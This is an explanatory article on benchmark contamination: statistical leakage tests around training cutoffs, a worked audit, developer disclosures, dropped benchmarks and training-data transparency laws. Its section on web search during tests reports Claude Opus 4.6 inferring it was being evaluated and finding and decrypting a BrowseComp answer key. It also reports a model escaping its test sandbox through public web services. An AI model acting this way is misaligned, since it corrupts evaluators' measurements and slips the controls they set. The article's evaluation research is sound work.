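Zhang and Stadie next looked for jumps in real models' scores, starting with the dated programming problems of LiveCodeBench. They compared pass rates on problems from the 160 days before and after each model's cutoff, then subtracted the change for models with 2025 cutoffs. Those models could have seen all the problems, so any change in their scores around the earlier dates should reflect difficulty rather than exposure.

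GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 9.0 percentage points more than the controls' at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Both drops were significant, but none of the ten comparisons at other dates were significant. Because the two drops came at different dates, memory is the most likely explanation.

GPT-4o's result is the more reliable of the two. It stayed at 8 to 10 points for windows of 100 to 300 days, although the shorter windows had too few problems for statistical significance. Claude's result became borderline when the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

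These drops apply only near the cutoffs. To correct GPT-4o's score for the whole benchmark, the researchers tried to extend the later trend in its pass rate back to the earlier problems. The correction ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points depending on the shape of the curve and the period they used, so they don't report a corrected score.

The same test was less successful on newer models. GPT-5 Mini and a 2025 version of Kimi K2 showed no jump. DeepSeek-V3's only significant drops came two and three months before its July 2024 cutoff. GPT-5's jump was significantly negative, at −11.9 points, because the control models improved more than it did on the later problems. Leakage can't cause a negative jump, so the controls were unsuitable for GPT-5.

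### Four flagship models on forecasting questions

For forecasting, Zhang and Stadie collected 1,646 yes-or-no questions settled between July 2024 and July 2026. They compared four models with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoffs are in January 2026. The last column shows the smallest jump that the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting:

| Model | Declared cutoff | Jump (95% interval) | Detectable jump |
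|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 (−0.055 to +0.055) | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 (−0.092 to +0.066) | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 (−0.130 to +0.007) | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 (−0.007 to +0.070) | 0.053 |

None of the jumps was significant, but this is weak evidence that the models had no memory of the outcomes. The planted articles produced a jump of 0.052 in the twin model. For every model in the table except GPT-5.5, the test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a jump of that size. Developers also train their models on news, so these models have probably memorized at least some of the outcomes from before their cutoffs.

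In another test, Zhang and Stadie compared five models with GPT-5, which they chose because its scores on new questions resembled those of the main model under test, Qwen3.5-35B. They found no significant leakage and concluded that the models' apparent advantages on older questions came from recency alone.

That conclusion is too strong. Only MiniMax-M3 had a significant advantage on the older questions in the first place. The dividing date, July 2025, also falls before MiniMax-M3's cutoff and probably before Qwen3.5's. Both models could therefore have memorized outcomes from both periods, and equal leakage in each would have canceled out. The smallest effects the test could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098.

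### The GPT-5.5 result

Zhang and Stadie did find a jump for GPT-5.5 when they compared it with other OpenAI models. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so they can't contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie asked GPT-5.5 the same questions after the outcomes were known and subtracted the scores that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 had earned with their original forecasts.

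At GPT-5.5's cutoff of December 1, 2025, the jump was 0.078, based on 60 questions before the cutoff and 339 after it. The size varied with the choices in the analysis:

| Variation | Jump (95% interval) | Questions before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days on each side | +0.078 (+0.057 to +0.124) | 60 / 339 |
| 60 days on each side | +0.087 (+0.067 to +0.218) | 47 / 284 |
| 120 days on each side | +0.061 (+0.024 to +0.093) | 65 / 434 |
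| 90 days, only forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead | +0.108 (+0.057 to +0.192) | 31 / 300 |
| False cutoff, March 1, 2026 | +0.007 (−0.020 to +0.041) | 339 / 400 |
| False cutoff, April 1, 2026 | +0.030 (+0.004 to +0.065) | 285 / 404 |

The paper's main text reports the 120-day figure, 0.061, while the appendix presents the 90-day figure as the main result. Both are significant, so the finding holds with either.

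A gradual difference between the models is also unlikely to explain the result. GPT-5.5's advantage over the older models would have had to shrink by at least 0.026 per month, but after the cutoff it shrank by only about 0.0015 per month.

The results call for caution because the method found a significant jump in April 2026, a date without a cutoff, when there should have been none. GPT-5.4 also had a jump of 0.048 at first, but it was no longer significant once the researchers matched how far ahead the older models had made their forecasts. Jumps at dates without a cutoff reached 0.048 in size, so GPT-5.5's jump of 0.078 stands out, but less than its narrow interval suggests.

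The interval may be too narrow. The researchers accounted for similarities among questions from the same website and month, but 60 questions from about three months and four websites form at most a dozen such groups. Methods of this kind often underestimate uncertainty with so few groups.

The 0.078 also conflicts with the comparison against other companies' models, which gave a non-significant 0.034 for the same model and date. Zhang and Stadie argue that the 0.034 is too low because MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 may have memorized many of the same outcomes, so subtracting their scores would remove part of GPT-5.5's leakage. The comparison between companies was also noisier. Their explanation is plausible, and the two intervals overlap, but the comparisons also used different questions. Running both on the same 399 questions would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of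 control.

GPT-5.5 probably benefited from knowing some outcomes, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. It could have learned them from ordinary news reports, so this wouldn't mean that OpenAI trained it on ForecastBench. An auditor could enlarge the group of 60 questions by asking GPT-5 Mini for new forecasts with web search switched off. GPT-5 Mini's declared cutoff is May 2024, so it can't have memorized the outcomes. More questions are available, since the comparison with MiniMax-M3 alone included 130 from the same 90 days.

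## What can an auditor check, and what must developers disclose?

What an auditor can conclude depends mainly on how much of the model and its training data the developer makes available. Each level of access in this table usually also permits the tests in the rows above it:

| Access | Usable tests | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
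| Answers only | Questions about dated events; recitation; requests for canary strings; scores before and after the cutoff | A recited item or string was in the training data; a drop in scores shows only that something changed | Very little, because the model may refuse or fail to recall | Treating a drop in scores as proof of contamination |
| Token probabilities | Ranking a canary string against unused ones; published order against shuffled orders; published items against randomly withheld ones | Training on the items, at a known false-alarm rate, if the selection or order was random; otherwise only familiarity | No trace large enough for the test to detect | Comparing old items with newer ones |
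| Open weights | The same tests on a fixed version with no hidden prompt; training a copy on test items to learn what the tests can detect | The same, and other auditors can repeat the test | Contamination as heavy as the planted amount is unlikely | Assuming that open weights come with open data |
| Open training data | Searches for exact copies and near-copies | The item was in the data, with its source and number of copies | No copy that the search could recognize | Assuming that every item found raised the score |
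| Developer's cooperation | The same searches on unpublished data; collection records; earlier versions of the model | The same as for open data, but for a closed model | As much as the records are complete | Searching only the pretraining data |

Training a copy of a model on benchmark items can make a contamination test look more sensitive than it is, because the copy was trained on those items more recently than a model whose pretraining included them early on.

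### Base rates

A positive result means little if the test also flags most clean models. Suppose that 30 of 100 models are contaminated, and that a test flags 90% of the contaminated models and 80% of the clean ones. It then flags 83 models, of which 27 are contaminated and 56 are clean. A positive result therefore raises the probability that a model is contaminated only from 30% to about 33%.

The result is much more informative if the test gives fewer false alarms:

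| Clean models flagged | Chance of contamination after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 18% |
| 20% | 66% | 5% |
| 5% | 89% | 4% |

Zhang and Stadie compared earlier and later forecasting questions and got false alarms for four of five models, so an 80% false-alarm rate is plausible.

A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the new items are harder than the old ones, two tests that compare scores on old and new items will both falsely indicate contamination. Testing whether the model can recite the items doesn't depend on difficulty in that way.

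### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer releases a model called Larch on September 10, 2026, declares a cutoff of March 2026, and gives outsiders access only to the model's answers. The benchmark consists of coding problems, about 100 a month, each with its publication date. The audit is in early December.

The auditor first bounds the cutoff. With web search off and no system prompt, Larch correctly names the people involved in several unexpected events up to May 20. Its training data therefore extends to at least that date, two months past the declared cutoff. The data can't extend past September 10, because the auditor is testing the version released that day.

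Problems from January to April could have been in the training data, and problems from after September 10 could not. The auditor sets aside the problems in between, which leaves 400 earlier problems and 250 later ones. The auditor should fix these dates before looking at the scores, because an auditor who tries many windows will eventually find one where scores drop.

The auditor next tests recitation by giving Larch the number and title of each problem and asking for the official solution. Larch reproduces six of the earlier solutions word for word, including arbitrary variable names, and none of the later ones. If lucky matches were equally likely for every problem, all six would fall among the earlier ones about 5% of the time, so the count alone isn't decisive. The variable names are better evidence, because they are very unlikely to match by chance. But six problems out of 400 can add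 at most 1.5 percentage points to Larch's score.

To estimate the total effect, the auditor gives the same problems to a clean control, a model released in December 2025 that can't have seen any of them:

| | January–April | After September 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 400 | 250 |
| Solved by Larch | 280 (70%) | 145 (58%) |
| Solved by the control | 208 (52%) | 120 (48%) |
| Solved only by Larch | 104 | 55 |
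| Solved only by the control | 32 | 30 |

Larch's score drops by 12 points and the control's by 4, so the estimated effect of memory is 8 points. Put another way, Larch's lead over the control shrinks from 0.18 to 0.10. The uncertainty of each lead depends on how often only one of the models solved a problem, which was 34% of the time in both periods:

variance of the lead = (share of problems that only one model solved − lead²) / number of problems

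This gives (0.34 − 0.0324)/400, or 0.00077, for the earlier period and (0.34 − 0.01)/250, or 0.00132, for the later one. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, about 0.046, or 4.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 8 points, from −1 to +17.

The auditor can therefore report that Larch's training data contained at least six of the problems, and that memory raised its score on the January–April problems by an estimated 8 points (interval −1 to +17). Some of that estimate may reflect Larch's more recent knowledge rather than memory, since its knowledge is fresher than the control's. The auditor can check for this by testing whether Larch's lead stays about the same throughout the later period, when neither model could have seen the problems.

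The best measure of Larch's ability is its score of 58% on the later problems, with an interval of 52% to 64%, because that score needs no correction for memory. Halving the width of the interval for the memory effect would take four times as many problems, including 1,000 later ones, and the benchmark would not have published that many later problems until about July 2027.

### What developers report about contamination

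A developer can search its own training data, but outsiders usually see only a short account of the result. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on contamination. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, which summarizes that section, Anthropic filtered test material out of the training data but regarded some leakage as inevitable. Anthropic filtered images by perceptual hash, a code computed from how an image looks, so a resized copy still matches.

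For SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each repair with the official one and give it a memorization score from 0 to 1. *Section 6*, a summary of the card's chapter on capabilities, reports that the results held up at every threshold for removing suspicious repairs. This is good evidence that word-for-word recall did not produce the gains, but weaker evidence against partial memory, because a model could remember a hidden requirement and still satisfy it with its own code.

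Anthropic gave less detail for Claude Opus 4.7. It said in a footnote that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems, and that the model still improved on Opus 4.6 when those problems were excluded. As *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores* points out, Anthropic still reported the unadjusted 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to the original test. It did not identify the flagged problems or give the score without them, so nobody else could check the claim.

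Developers can also be wrong about their own data. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles. It later corrected the model's *System Card* (2025) to say that the training data had also included the public test set. The reported scores came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on, so the error did not invalidate them.

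A date is often the only evidence that a test was new to a model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 69.3 for its predecessor. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) rules out contamination because the exam opened on March 21, after the model's training data cutoff. That reasoning holds only if the cutoff also covers post-training. Otherwise, the problems could have entered the data in the two months between the exam and Anthropic's release of the model on May 28.

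Contamination also gets little attention in research papers. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and found that few dealt with it.

### Benchmarks that developers have dropped

OpenAI said it abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because models had seen some of the solutions and many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs. It first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had considered almost impossible.

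To check the tests, OpenAI selected 138 problems from the set of 500 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't ask for.

These figures make the later 97% score suspicious. A system with that score failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Memory of the repairs or of the projects' later history would explain this. Stronger models may also be better at guessing what a test expects, and the engineers may have judged some problems too harshly.

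OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It had found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete official repair. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because of faulty tasks rather than contamination. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while software engineers judged 249 to be. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

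Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about images, out of the Mythos Preview card. According to *Section 6*, the company could not resolve its concerns about contamination.

### Dates required by law

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including the period in which the data was collected, whether collection is ongoing, and when they first used the datasets in development. The date of first use can help an auditor, because a dataset that was first used before a test was published and hasn't been updated since can't contain copies of the published test.

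The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of training content for every general-purpose model on the European market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers have to include. The summary has to cover every stage of training, including post-training, but the template asks for few dates. The table compares them with those in Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5:

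| Data | Dates that the template requires | Dates that Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | Month and year of the latest collection | July 2026 |
| Web pages that the developer crawled | First and last month | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Large public datasets | Approximate dates, if known, but only for datasets without a link | None |
| Licensed and other private datasets | None | None |
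| User data and AI-generated data | None | None |

The date when a developer last collected data is the most useful date for an audit because it covers post-training data. But Opus 5's last collection was in the same month as its release, so the date adds nothing to what an auditor knows from the release date. It would be more useful to an evaluator if the developer had stopped collecting data well before release.

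An auditor can't tell from the template whether a particular benchmark was in the data. Developers have to list a public dataset individually only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data they used of that type, such as text. If a developer used a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. A benchmark of 1,000 questions might have a few hundred thousand tokens.

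Anthropic's summary mentions Common Crawl and "specialized datasets" from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where researchers also publish benchmarks, but gives no links. The template also calls for the internet domains that supplied the most text, but Anthropic instead describes types of site and lists domain endings such as .com and .org.

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether the developer used a specific work. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the obligation has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Office could not enforce it until a year later. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

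Many summaries appeared only as enforcement approached. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had not published any. By August 7, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries and considered 20 missing, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

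By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. The models without a summary included Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The list is preliminary, and the lab may have overlooked some summaries because developers publish them in different places.

The tracker grades summaries using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Opus 5 got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+. Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, got an A and an A+. The grades mainly reflect whether people can use a summary to exercise legal rights such as copyright, so a high grade doesn't mean an auditor could rule out contamination.

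### Searching open training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for each test item. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) did this in *LessLeak-Bench* for 83 software benchmarks and the public pretraining data of StarCoder, a family of coding models. Their automated search covered about 1.7 trillion pairs of one benchmark item and one training document.

The search broke each text into overlapping pairs of neighboring tokens and compared the two sets using the Jaccard coefficient:

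Jaccard coefficient = number of token pairs in both texts / number of token pairs in either text

If two texts contain 100 distinct token pairs in total and share 75 of them, the coefficient is 0.75. The researchers flagged anything above 0.7, which gave 6,643 possible matches. Two experienced programmers then checked each one by hand. Code with renamed variables still counted as a copy if the logic was the same.

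The manual check confirmed 1,530 leaked items. The average share of leaked items was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. Some individual benchmarks had higher shares, such as QuixBugs, a small set of faulty programs, at 100% and SWE-bench Verified at 10.6%. These rates are minimums, because the manual check could remove false matches but could not find copies that the automated search had missed.

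The SWE-bench Verified result also shows that training data can contain benchmark items before the benchmark is published. StarCoder came out in 2023, a year before OpenAI published the test. The researchers attribute some leaks to the training data and the benchmark drawing on the same software projects. Comparing publication dates would have missed all of these leaks.

On APPS, a set of programming problems, StarCoder-7B's pass rate was 4.9 times as high on the leaked problems as on the others. Memorization probably accounts for part of the difference, but the leaked problems may also have been easier. Testing a model that had not seen the leaked problems would help separate the two explanations.

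StarCoder's public data covers pretraining. For Olmo 3, a family of models released in November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI also published the post-training data and intermediate versions of the models. An auditor can therefore find out at which stage a test item entered the training data and whether the score rose afterwards. An auditor can't do either with a European summary, even if the developer fills in every field.

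### Private and regularly renewed tests

Evaluators can avoid much of this work by keeping test items out of the training data. OpenAI advises protecting published datasets with passwords and strictly filtering training data for canary strings. It also recommends tests that experts write privately, such as its own GDPval, a set of professional tasks graded by trained reviewers. It acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources.

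A private test can still leak when an evaluator runs it on a commercial model, because the questions go to the model's developer. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 summary that it may train on chats and coding sessions if users allow it, so evaluators need to turn that setting off and check their contract terms.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI and its reviewers could identify the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they had access to the hidden tests. Writing new tasks doesn't guarantee better grading. DeepSWE's 113 coding tasks were written from scratch to avoid contamination, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that some valid solutions failed because the tests had been written around a single reference solution.

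A test can stay public and recent if its questions are replaced regularly, but the new questions have to be more recent than the training cutoffs of the models being tested. ArXivMath has a new set of problems each month, based on the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, on the 49 problems from June 2026. The model's knowledge cutoff is also June 2026, and Anthropic says it can't rule out that some of the abstracts were in the training data.

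Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools, compared with 86.73% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 49 problems, that gap is about two correct answers, so even slight contamination could account for it. Larger monthly sets would make the comparison more reliable but take more work to write and check.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the cost of renewal with a simple model. A question is most useful for comparing leading AI systems when its difficulty is close to what they can do, and it becomes less useful as developers and models become familiar with it:

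usefulness = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when difficulty and capability are equal. Exposure runs from 0 for an unknown question to 1 for a completely predictable one, so an exposure of 0.6 removes 60% of a question's usefulness. As models improve, evaluators need harder questions, and fewer experts can write them.

Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises ever faster with its difficulty. Their supporting data comes from micro1, a company that supplies expert workers, and doesn't directly measure the cost of renewing a benchmark. They argue that private producers will invest too little in valid tests, because everyone benefits from a valid test but its producer earns only part of its value. They recommend keeping a changing pool of questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing and grading them, with independent oversight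 and public funding.

### Web search during a test

A model with web access can find a benchmark's answers online during a test even if none of them were in its training data. BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions, tests whether a model can find obscure information online. Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis* reports that BrowseComp answers had leaked through research papers, their appendices and GitHub pages. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken its final answers to 11 questions from such material.

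In nine cases, the model came across the answer during an ordinary search. In the other two, it worked out that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark, and found and decrypted the answers, according to samsen-knowledge.pages.dev's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*. One of these attempts used 40.5 million tokens. The rate of such unintended solutions was 0.87% (about 11 questions) when several agents worked together and 0.24% (about three) for a single agent.

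Eleven questions can change the total score by at most 0.87 points. The more serious problem is that the number of such questions may grow, because each paper that quotes a question and its answer adds another page that later models can find.

For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test. It also let the model open only web addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results. In earlier internal tests, a model had been able to use public web services to run its own code outside the test environment and make arbitrary web requests. Claude Opus 5 reviewed every transcript for signs of copied answers, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong.

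Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with search and other tools and 60.9% without them. The safeguards make it more likely that the extra 4.1 points came from legitimate research, but a blocklist can't include pages that nobody has found yet. Evaluators should switch search off if they want to measure only what a model learned in training. If they want to measure research skill, they should save every page the model opens so that others can check where its answers came from.
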